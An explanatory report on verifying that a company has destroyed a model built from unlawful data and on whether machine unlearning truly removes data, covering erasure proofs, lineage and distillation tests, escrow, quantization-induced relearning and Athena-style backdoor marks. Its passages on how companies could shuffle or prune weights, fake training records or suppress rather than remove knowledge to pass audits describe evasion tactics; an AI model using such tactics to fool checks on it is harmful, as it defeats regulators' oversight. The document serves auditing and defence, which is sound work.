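Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is, and the contents stay on the drive until something overwrites them. The current US guide to erasing storage properly is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its July 2025 draft described the aim as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". One method is to destroy the key to an encrypted drive. The draft also added a section on erasing data from cloud storage, where a company can't shred a drive that it rents and shares with other customers.

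An inspector who watches a technician follow the guide can be confident that the model is gone from that drive. To check a device remotely, the inspector can use a proof of secure erasure. In a simple version, the inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests a response that the device can give in time only if it has stored all of that data. A device that still held the model would not have enough room.

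Most of these protocols assume that the device gets no outside help, because a second computer could store the data and supply the answers. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols and proves them secure without this assumption. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical tests of such protocols. They were feasible, though slow devices could need several seconds.

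Researchers designed these protocols for cheap internet-connected devices, so the protocols might suit a model installed on home security cameras such as Ring's. They are less useful for a data centre, where the company could have drives that the inspector doesn't know about. Even a perfect proof covers only one device at one time, so a copy made the day before on another device would survive.

### Logs of copying

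Storage systems can log every time somebody reads, copies or deletes a file. If the log begins on the day the company created the model, an inspector can use it to find copies that are missing from the inventory. Engineers can also link the log entries with hashes, which makes later changes to them detectable.

This protects the entries the system recorded, but an engineer might have copied the file by a route the system didn't monitor. Chip-level logging would close some of these gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that occasionally save a snapshot, or a signed hash, of the weights in their memory. It rates the idea's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. Neither kind of log helps much if it starts only after the regulator's order.

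### Training records for the replacement

A company that deletes its model will usually want to sell a new one. Training records can show where the new model came from, but not what happened to the old one.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give an auditor a "training transcript" of the data, code and checkpoints. The auditor picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. To stop a developer from faking the training history, the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one record would change both.

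The auditor can also use a check that takes less computation. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data that the developer says came immediately before it. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this check needed only 1% of the data to expose invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any training that the auditor repeats.

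The protocol can miss small additions of undeclared data, and Choi and colleagues say it therefore can't yet detect copyright violations. This is a serious gap for an order like Everalbum's, which covers models developed even partly with the data. Suppose an auditor repeats 50 of a model's 1,000 training segments, chosen at random. If the company secretly used unlawful photos in 100 segments, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of those segments. If it put all the photos in one segment, the chance is 5%.

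Even when the auditor picks the right segment, the effect of a few photos on the weights might be hard to notice. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. Two runs of the same segment on the same data can therefore end with slightly different weights, and the auditor has to allow for differences of that size.

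Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this uncertainty by fixing the order of every operation. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters and released its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same weights, down to the last bit. An undeclared photo would normally change the result, but to detect it someone would have to repeat the step in which the company used it. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. A face recognition company could hardly release its customers' faces to volunteers, so it would need an auditor it trusted.

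Other recent designs reduce the burden. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to hashes of its checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data, then keeps only the segments selected for checking. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, but the auditor still has to see the checkpoints and batches of data.

A company could avoid that disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about its model without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops such proofs for the training of language models. They take a lot of computation because the company has to prove a very long series of calculations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that took just under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters.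 At a second each, 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours. That might be acceptable for a small face recognition network, but a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters.

None of these methods shows that the company obtained its data lawfully. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that existing research assumes the declared dataset is authentic. A company can falsely label its users' photos as licensed pictures and still give a valid proof that it trained on them.

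### Comparing two sets of weights

If the company has no training records, or the auditor doesn't trust them, the auditor can use a lineage test to check the new model for signs of the old one. The most reliable tests compare the two models' weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began from separate random weights. Random starting weights put the units in each layer of a network in no particular order, so unit 12 in one model would not be expected to resemble unit 12 in another. Fine-tuning alters the units but keeps them in the same order. The test pairs each unit in the first model with its closest counterpart in the second and measures how closely the pairs follow the same order. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least that much agreement if the models were independent.

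Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 possible pairs of 21 public language models. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. It worked even on a model fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

An evader can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that matches the units between two models twice, each time using a different set of internal values. Shuffling should rearrange both sets in the same way. This version still separated related from unrelated models, even when one layer of a related model had been retrained from scratch, but its p-values lack the first version's mathematical guarantee. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another signature that perfectly separated related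 and unrelated pairs of small networks after shuffling and rescaling, while one simpler comparison did no better than chance.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that an evader could make image classifiers harder to detect by pruning them, or removing some of their weights. Removing more than half also made the classifiers much less accurate. Evaders may find better methods, and *modelDNA* (2026) notes that attacks have already defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

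Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. If a company retrained from scratch on the same unlawful photos, the new model would therefore count as independent of the old one.

### Testing a product from outside

A regulator often can't get the weights of a suspected product, especially if another company sells it. Black-box tests use only the product's answers.

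Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model was derived from a supposed parent by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test reports a link only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the supposed parent than with every model in a control group. In trials with over 600 models, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. The test could wrongly link two medical models built separately for the same task, and it could miss a real link after heavy fine-tuning.

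*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions, chosen because the original model consistently gets them wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. A descendant of the original model tends to repeat those mistakes. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models, the test caught 87.8% of descendants across 770 pairs, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues caught 19.4%. Differences in prompt format explain much of that gap. When every model received plain prompts, *Stemma* caught 89.8% and the best older method caught 81.6%.

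A false-positive rate of 1% is still too high for screening many products. If a regulator tested 1,000 chatbots, of which ten descended from a deleted model, it could expect about nine correct accusations and ten false ones. The test is more useful when the regulator already has reason to suspect a particular product. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the test as the sole basis for enforcement. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they did not test it against somebody trying to evade it.

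### Models trained on another model's outputs

Before deleting a model, a company could train a new one on the old model's outputs, a method called distillation. The two models may share no weights.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it was easier to detect distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), with an earlier version of the suspected model. The method measures how much better the later version predicts each possible teacher's text than the earlier version does, then compares these improvements.

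When researchers knew that one of four candidate models was the teacher, they picked the right one almost every time. Deciding whether any distillation had happened was harder. The test detected 13 of 19 distilled models, including all 12 trained on the outputs of two reasoning models but only one of the seven trained on the outputs of a non-reasoning model. It produced no false positives when its calibration data included other models trained on the same teacher's outputs, but five in 19 cases when the data included none.

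A regulator would usually be in the second position, unless someone had trained a few sample students from the model before it was deleted. The test also needs the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to each piece of text, which many commercial services don't reveal. In trials on real models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the test failed completely when it was given only the teacher's final answers without the reasoning.

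*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) extends distillation detection to image generators. Its method needs the student model's weights but not the teacher's weights or training data.

| Test | What the tester needs from the old model | What the tester needs from the new model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
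| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to new prompts | Answers | Found 80–90% of links; 90–95% of reported links were real |
| *Stemma* | Internal scores once, then stored answers | Answers | Found 87.8% with 1% false positives |
| Rawat and colleagues | Generated text, including reasoning | Text probabilities, also from an earlier version | Found 13 of 19; up to 5 of 19 false accusations |

### Keeping a reference copy

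All of these tests require something from the model the company has been ordered to destroy. If the company deletes the model promptly and nobody has saved that evidence first, the regulator can't use it to recognise a descendant.

Keeping the training data instead would create a similar problem. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes an earlier test that compares a suspect model's performance on the original training data and on similar data set aside beforehand. To allow this test, a company like Everalbum would have to keep photos that the order also requires it to delete.

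Escrow could solve this. Before deleting the model, the company would give a copy to an independent custodian, which could use it only for checks that the regulator approved. The custodian could keep the copy encrypted on a machine without a network connection, divide the key between two people, and would erase the copy on a fixed date. The Everalbum order might already have allowed escrow, because it let the company keep material when a government agency's request required it.

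If a custodian keeps a full copy, the model still exists, and a leak would defeat the order. People whose photos are in the training data may reasonably object. A safer option is to keep only a fingerprint, such as file hashes, a small sample of weights, or Stemma's 40 questions with the original answers. Nobody could run the model from these. But investigators couldn't use a fingerprint for tests invented later, as they could with a full copy.

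The custodian also has to make sure the company hands over the right model. Before the product closes, it could send the same inputs to the deposited copy and the product on sale and check that the answers agree. The custodian should also make the fingerprint itself and timestamp it before anyone names a suspect. Otherwise a company could design a fingerprint to match a competitor's product, the kind of false claim that *FIT-Print* (2025) tries to prevent.

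A reasonable compromise would be to hold the full model for perhaps a year, while inspectors check the replacement and any suspected derivatives, and then keep only the fingerprint.

### A face recognition company, check by check

Suppose a company called Halden trained a face recognition model, V3, partly on photos from a family album app without the users' permission. A regulator orders it to destroy V3 and everything derived from it. Halden plans to sell a replacement, V4, which it says it trained from scratch on licensed photos.

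Halden lists 36 model files. Its storage log shows a 37th, which an engineer once copied for a contractor. The contractor finds the file, its hash matches V3's, and an inspector watches the contractor erase it. The custodian takes V3 into escrow and confirms that it gives the same results as the live product. Halden then erases its own drives.

Next, the auditor reruns 50 of V4's 1,000 training segments and finds nothing wrong. The custodian compares V4's weights with V3's and finds no sign of shared ancestry. It also checks for distillation by running V3 on some of V4's training pictures, to see whether Halden used V3's embeddings as V4's training targets.

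Finally, the regulator examines a door lock from one of Halden's former customers. The lock reveals only whether two pictures show the same person. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) describes an attempt to develop an ownership test for such limited answers, and reports that no earlier one was known. The custodian could also adapt Stemma's approach by collecting pairs of volunteers' faces that V3 gets wrong but other models get right. If the lock made most of the same mistakes as V3, the regulator would have good reason to demand its weights. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for this adaptation.

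| Check | Result in the example | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and logs | 37 files, including one Halden had missed | That nobody copied a model outside the logged systems |
| Erasure | All declared drives are clean | That there are no undeclared drives |
| Training records | No discrepancy in 50 segments | What happened in the other 950, and whether the licences are real |
| Weight comparison | No sign that V4 started from V3 | That V4 never used the app's photos or V3's outputs |
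| Distillation check | V4's training answers don't match V3's embeddings | That Halden didn't use V3 in another way, such as to choose or sort the pictures |
| Test of the door lock | The lock repeats few of V3's mistakes | That the maker hasn't disguised V3, and that other products don't use it |

After these checks, the regulator could be fairly confident that Halden was not selling V3 or a fine-tuned version of it, but could not rule out that a former engineer had a copy of V3 on a laptop. It would still need sworn statements about the list of drives, the licences and the names of customers, because all of these came from Halden.

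### What would settle the matter

The only way to come close to proving that a model is gone is to control where it can be copied, starting the day training begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. It would use existing AI hardware, with guards, access controls and inspections of the wiring. The design is meant to let parties who don't trust each other check how AI computing power is used. But if a model had been kept in such a facility since training began, erasing the facility's storage would leave few places where a copy could remain.

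A developer of a very large model might accept these conditions, but Halden could not, because its customers need the model in their door locks. No regulator can impose these conditions on a model that has already spread.

For ordinary companies, a realistic trial would be more useful than another test of one method. One team would train a model, copy it, fine-tune it, disguise some of the copies and distil others. A second team, with the powers and budget of a regulator, would try to find them all. None of the studies above tried this. The share of copies the second team missed would give regulators their first estimate of how often a company could pass every check and still have the model.

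## Whether unlearning removes what the data contributed

If a company keeps its model and says it has unlearned the data, a regulator needs to know whether the data's contribution is gone. With large language models, the usual methods often only hide that contribution, and the information can return after routine changes to the model. Unlearning works better on small models and when only a few records need to be removed.

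### Removing, suppressing and inferring

A company that says it has unlearned data may have retrained the model without it, tried to remove it from the existing weights, or only suppressed it in outputs. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what these techniques do and what lawmakers hope they will do.

Suppressing an output doesn't remove what the data contributed. An output filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so its developer probably trained it on pictures of him. Even if the image generator was never trained on one, the system as a whole still contains information about what he looks like.

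Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photos of Mickey Mouse, apparently from places like Disney World, and the generator can still draw something very like him. Similarly, a language model might produce a phone number that its developer deleted from the training data, because it has learned the general pattern of phone numbers.

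The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on the user's prompt. Suppose a company retrains a model without one woman's medical records but keeps those of similar patients. If a user types in her age and address, the model may still correctly predict her illness.

The fourth is between outputs and their uses. A chemistry model could explain one ordinary reaction to someone who already has the rest of a recipe for a toxic molecule. The explanation is harmless on its own, and unlearning can't control what the user does with it.

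Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used six methods to make a language model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. With five of them, the model could no longer identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger".

Which mismatches matter depends on why the regulator acted. Bogen and colleagues write that if people didn't consent to the use of their data, suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy. It may also be acceptable for the model to infer things about those people from data the company used with consent. Many of the FTC's deletion orders were about consent or deception. For such orders, the best standard for an unlearned model is a model trained without the data, even if that model can still answer some questions about those people.

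### How a benchmark measures forgetting

Researchers usually can't retrain a large language model from scratch, so they test unlearning on a smaller version of the problem. The TOFU benchmark consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a language model on all of them and another copy on everything except the forget set, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the total. They then use an unlearning method to try to remove the forget set from the first copy, and compare the result with the second. Because the authors are invented, neither copy could have learned about them anywhere else.

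One of TOFU's main scores, "forget quality", comes from a statistical test of whether the two models' outputs on the forget set follow the same distribution. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that the score is the test's p-value, so a high score means the test didn't detect a difference between the models' outputs. A separate score measures how useful the model still is.

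The MUSE benchmark uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. It gives the model the beginning of a passage and measures how closely the continuation matches the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also tests whether the model can answer questions about the content. Researchers were still using both benchmarks in November 2026, when *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* compared unlearned models with retrained ones.

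A perfect result on these benchmarks would match the score of a model retrained without the data, which is usually above zero. A model retrained without the Harry Potter novels still scores 14.3 for matching their text and 28.9 on questions about them, probably in part because its training data includes fan-written pages about the series. A score of zero can indicate damage. Gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge scored zero on the novels, but also on the material it was supposed to keep.

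*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the TOFU benchmark. The best, a variant of negative preference optimization called SimNPO, came close to the retrained model on memorisation (0.32 against 0.31, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge) and on usefulness (1.00 against 0.99). But it scored only 0.63 for privacy, against 1.00 for the retrained model. The privacy score is based on membership inference, so this gap means the unlearned model still treated the forget set differently from text it had never seen. Ordinary negative preference optimization removed more than necessary, scoring 0.52 on memorisation. It scored only 0.06 for privacy, which shows that forgetting too much can also make the removed data stand out.

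Measures of unlearning are imperfect. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget set's facts and 30 without them, then checked whether each measure could separate the two groups. A common score based on word overlap ranked a model with the facts above one without them 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best measure did so 95% of the time.

### Asking about the same fact differently

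In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget set at the end of its training. Peleg and colleagues object that this doesn't reflect a deployed model, in which the unwanted facts are entangled with everything else the model learned. They instead tested facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had learned during its original training.

The researchers chose 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and counted a fact as forgotten only if none of their questions got the model to reveal it. Some questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff instead of how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. Others referred to the disaster only indirectly, such as by its date.

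| Share of facts the model still revealed | Older test, direct questions | New test, all questions | New test, after unlearning with better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Negative preference optimization | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's internal values | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method | 0% | 4% | 0% |

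The older test made two of these methods look far better than they were. The last column shows that the choice of unlearning data can matter as much as the method. Negative preference optimization improved greatly when the researchers included reversed questions and a wider range of facts to keep in that data, though RMU did not.

JensUn++ also kept nearly all of the model's other knowledge, but it suppresses facts rather than removing them, by training the model to refuse. A typical answer is that it can't verify the information. Nobody had trained a version of this Llama model without the Challenger disaster in its data, so there was no retrained model for comparison. The 0% therefore shows that the questions didn't bring out the facts, which might still be in the weights.

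### What happens when a company compresses the model

Companies often compress a finished language model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The usual technique, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as 16 for 4-bit quantization.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence that quantization can undo unlearning. It tested unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's other knowledge. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. Researchers have since designed newer methods to address the problem.

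Their results for the Harry Potter novels show the difference between unlearning and retraining:

| Model | Match with the novels' text, uncompressed | Match with the novels' text, 4-bit | Knowledge of material to keep, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent with protection | 13.0 | 75.6 | 51.3 |
| Negative preference optimization with protection | 12.4 | 70.9 | 50.4 |

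Before compression, the two unlearned models appear to retain slightly less of the novels than the retrained model does, but once compressed, they reproduce the novels almost as well as the compressed original model does.

This happens because these methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4-bit quantization, the possible values are 25 apart, so anything between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 7, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8-bit quantization, the possible values are about 1.56 apart, so 5 becomes 4.7, 7 becomes 6.25, and the change survives. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise found that unlearning often failed at 4 bits but mostly survived at 8.

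A company could cause this failure without meaning to. Its engineers might unlearn the data, test the full-size model, and then release a compressed version that contains much of the data again.

Standard unlearning methods still had this problem in 2026. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, reported that unlearned models retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the news articles before 4-bit compression and 54% after it. Their own method simulates the rounding caused by compression while it unlearns, and changes only the layers that matter most for the data to be forgotten. In one version based on gradient ascent, the compressed model scored about as low on questions about the forgotten articles as a retrained model compressed in the same way (33.0 against 36.0), but it did worse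 on the material it was supposed to keep (38.9 against 46.5).

Two other recent methods also withstand compression fairly well. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the match with the Harry Potter text below 1 after 4-bit compression, though its score on questions about the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. *KUDA* (2026) found that knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, but its models lost some usefulness at 4 bits. A company that plans to compress its model can therefore prevent most of the rebound by choosing one of these methods and testing the version it will release.

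### Further training on harmless text

Companies and their customers also fine-tune models for new tasks, which provides a good test of what is left in the weights. A model retrained without the forgotten facts can't learn them from new text that doesn't contain them. If an unlearned model starts producing those facts after fine-tuning on such text, it must have kept at least part of the information.

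In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues found that training a model on a small amount of loosely related text could reverse unlearning. They concluded that the methods of the time "simply suppress the model outputs". Deeb and Roger found the same year that unlearned knowledge of business exam material returned after training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. They made a model unlearn 10 of TOFU's 200 invented authors, until it no longer gave their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set was about the same 10 authors but didn't ask for their names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

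Further training on similarly worded questions that never mentioned the forgotten authors consistently restored more of their names than training on questions about those authors. In one comparison using gradient ascent, the questions about the authors recovered no names, while the similarly worded questions recovered them quickly. The SCRUB method suppressed the names fastest, but further training restored them completely. In a separate Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

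These results suggest that the models had partly learned to avoid a type of answer. Training them to give that type of answer again, even about other people, undid the avoidance. Yoon and colleagues greatly reduced this reversal by rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning it. This also made unlearning faster and did less damage to the model's usefulness.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a harsher test, in which each unlearned model was trained again on the forget set to measure how quickly the knowledge returned. Any model can learn the facts from that data, but one that still holds traces of them should learn faster. Models unlearned with the paper's method relearned the facts more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, but faster than a model retrained without the data.

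Image models have the same weakness. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites recent work in which further training on the retain set alone restored recognition of forgotten categories for most unlearning methods, while retrained models stayed robust.

### Face recognition

Experiments on face recognition have been encouraging for classifiers, models that choose a name from a fixed list. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) removed one of 200 people from such a model, and several methods that also trained on the remaining people's photos matched exact unlearning. In a smaller test, *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) removed one person and came within 0.61% of a retrained model's overall score.

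Commercial systems like Everalbum's compare embeddings instead of choosing from a list. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) tried to make such a system forget 10 people. Gradient ascent reduced its accuracy at classifying them from 98% to less than 1%. But when Zakharov searched for one of them in a gallery of photos, the closest match was still the right person 98% of the time, the same as before.

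Zakharov's own method is designed to push the embeddings of a forgotten person's photos apart. This reduced correct matches to 66%, or 56% with 75,000 photos of other people added to the gallery. Both figures are still too high for someone who wants to become unsearchable.

But neither the 98% nor the 56% measures how much the people's photos still influence the model. As Zakharov notes, a face recognition model can match someone it has never seen, so a model retrained without the 10 people's photos might also have found them easily. The experiment would need such a model as a comparison to separate the photos' influence from this general ability.

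*RULER* (2026) looked for traces inside a model instead. It used a network trained to classify faces by gender, a task that doesn't require telling individuals apart. Before unlearning, when the identities to be forgotten made up 1% of the data, the measure of how strongly the network encoded them was 0.94, where 0.50 would mean no trace. Unlearning by gradient ascent or ordinary fine-tuning left this signal largely intact. Each experiment had only five runs, too few for statistical significance, but the result suggests that a model's visible task does not always reveal what it has stored.

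Unlearning poses a further problem for an order like Everalbum's, because the methods are designed to preserve a model's general ability to tell faces apart, which was most of what the company gained from millions of users' photos. Preserving it makes sense when a company removes 10 people, whose photos add almost nothing to that ability. But if half of the training photos were unlawful, a model retrained without them might be noticeably worse. An unlearned model that was as accurate as before would then have kept part of what the company gained from those photos. None of these face experiments removed close to half of the training data.

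### Leaving the data out before training

Developers can instead filter out unlawful data before training. The retrained models in the benchmarks give some idea of how well this works, because they were trained without the forget set. In the Harry Potter test, the retrained model's match with the novels stayed low after compression, and it scored higher than any of the unlearned models on knowledge of the material to be kept.

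That comparison favours filtering, because the researchers knew exactly which texts to leave out. A company has to find them among billions of documents, whether it uses filtering or unlearning. It might find a novel but miss long quotations in reviews, or find a woman's profile pictures but miss her face in the background of a stranger's wedding photo. Bogen and colleagues note that the software used to find such items makes mistakes, and that it is often unclear what should count. If somebody asks a company to remove pictures of her, the company has to decide whether to remove family photos that also show other people.

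### When unlearning could replace deletion

Unlearning is most credible as a substitute for deletion when only a few records are unlawful. Retraining one part of a sharded model removes them exactly, and small statistical models can have mathematical guarantees. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) showed that, for models whose error has a single lowest point, its quick removal method produces a model that differs from a fully retrained one by at most a constant times (*m*/*n*)² when *m* of *n* records are removed. Removing 100 records from a million gives a limit of 0.00000001 times the constant, and removing 10% of the records gives a limit a million times larger.

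They also proved that the approximate methods of the time failed if the company had used the deleted records to choose the model's settings. A company that wants to rely on such a guarantee therefore has to choose the settings again without those records. For a face classifier, approximate unlearning may be good enough if the company also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. The return of 10 invented authors' names is a reason to be more careful with language models. A regulator could reasonably accept unlearning for a language model only if the model still resembles a retrained one after compression and further training.

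Whether a company can remove **one large source**, such as a series of novels or every photo from one app, without deleting everything depends on when and how it used the source. Retraining in TOFU and MUSE takes much less compute than the word suggests, because researchers return to a model from before it was trained on the forget set and repeat only the fine-tuning. A company that added a source late in training could do the same if it kept an earlier checkpoint. If the whole source was confined to a separate sub-model, the company could discard that sub-model instead. Either would be a credible substitute for deleting everything, as long as the company also destroyed the later checkpoints and derived models. On current evidence, approximate unlearning would not be a credible substitute. The methods that survive compression can make the model less useful than retraining would, and their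 resistance to further training is less well tested. A large source may also have improved the model in ways that questions about its contents would not reveal.

Approximate unlearning is least credible for data used throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from most of its text. The company then has no clean checkpoint to return to except the random starting weights, and usually no model retrained without the data to compare with. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls evaluation "trivial" when an exactly unlearned model exists, but leaves that comparison out of its experiments as impractical. The company can train a new model without the data, delete the old one, or suppress the outputs and keep what the data contributed. Bogen and colleagues think regulators may have to accept reasonable efforts at removal and suppression instead of perfect results. That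 could be sensible when the main concern is that a chatbot will reveal someone's address, but it would leave a company that took the data unlawfully with most of the benefit.

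## Whether a regulator can verify unlearning

A regulator that receives only a finished model cannot verify that the company has unlearned the data. It can sometimes show that the company has not, especially if users marked their data before training. To confirm that the company followed a proper procedure, the regulator needs access to the training process, or to records that the company cannot rewrite later.

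### Different data can produce the same weights

Suppose two people upload the same wedding photo to an app, and the company trains its model on the first person's copy. The second person's copy would have produced exactly the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights which copy the company used. If the first person asks for their photo's influence to be removed, the company can truthfully say it could have built the existing model without that upload.

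*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different photos can produce nearly the same training step. A step depends on a batch's average slope, so for a single weight, a batch with slopes of 2 and 4 has the same effect as one with slopes of 1 and 5. A real network has many weights, and the averages rarely match exactly for all of them, but large batches of similar data have similar averages. The paper proves that, as batches grow, it becomes almost certain that a second dataset from the same source can reproduce every training step within any chosen margin of error.

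They also tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they looked for batches without it that would have almost the same effect. With batches of 1,000 images, the two resulting sets of weights were only about 0.000001 apart. They did not test language models, and they note that their substitute batches might not pass every check of a training record.

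The argument also weakens the training records described in section 8. An auditor has to allow for rounding differences, so a record that names the wrong data could still pass. Thudi and colleagues doubt that banning changes to old records would solve the problem, because a company could write a new one. Donaghy and colleagues' method of reproducing training down to the last bit would help, since an approximate match would no longer pass, but it could not distinguish between two copies of the same photo.

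Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the unlearning procedure can be audited. The company has to use a method that would remove the data if followed correctly, and give outsiders evidence that it followed the method. Even Guo and colleagues' certified removal requires this evidence, because its guarantee depends on the company having run the certified method.

A regulator with only the weights can find evidence against the company. If a model reproduces ten pages of a novel word for word, it almost certainly learned them from a copy. But failing to reproduce the novel doesn't prove that the company removed it.

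### Marking data before training

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, propose a test for users who prepare in advance:

1. Before uploading their data, a user secretly marks part of it. For example, they change four pixels in some of their photos and label those photos "truck", whatever they show.
2. The company trains an image classifier on everyone's data, and the classifier learns to answer "truck" when it sees the mark.
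3. The user checks that the mark works, then asks the company to delete their data.
4. Later, the user anonymously sends the classifier new photos with the same mark and counts how often it answers "truck".

Suppose marked photos get the marked answer 80% of the time if the model still uses the data, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The user sends ten photos. If each photo gets the marked answer with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* marked answers is

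[10! / (*k*! × (10 − *k*)!)] × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(10 − *k*).

Adding up the chances for five or more marked answers with *r* = 0.1 gives the rate of false alarms. Adding up those for four or fewer with *r* = 0.8 gives the rate of misses. A different threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other:

| Accuse the company at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more marked answers | 1.28% | 0.09% |
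| 5 or more | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 6 or more | 0.015% | 3.28% |

With a threshold of five, the test would wrongly accuse about one honest company in 600 and miss about one violation in 160.

The marks worked well in experiments on six sets of images and text, in which 5% of users marked half of their examples. Models that still used the data gave the marked answer 75% to almost 100% of the time on average. For marks that the models had never seen, the average was 0.08% to 26%. Individual users sometimes got misleading results, partly because their marks resembled someone else's. A user working alone with 30 queries missed up to 8% of violations, but three users who combined their results missed at most 0.04%.

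Sommer and colleagues suggest that the FTC could recruit volunteers and give them software for marking their data. The volunteers would have to hide who they were, because a company that recognised them could treat their queries differently. The test also covers only the model that answers the queries, so it can't detect a copy on another server.

The test can't be used on past data that nobody marked. An Ever user who uploaded photos in 2017 had no reason to mark them. Marking her copies now wouldn't help, because the originals that the company may have trained on didn't contain the mark. Most of the FTC's deletion orders cover data that a company collected before anyone thought of testing it. Marks would be more useful for monitoring a company after an order. Everalbum's order, for example, requires consent for future face recognition training, so volunteers could upload marked photos,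 refuse consent, and test later models for the mark.

### Membership inference on large models

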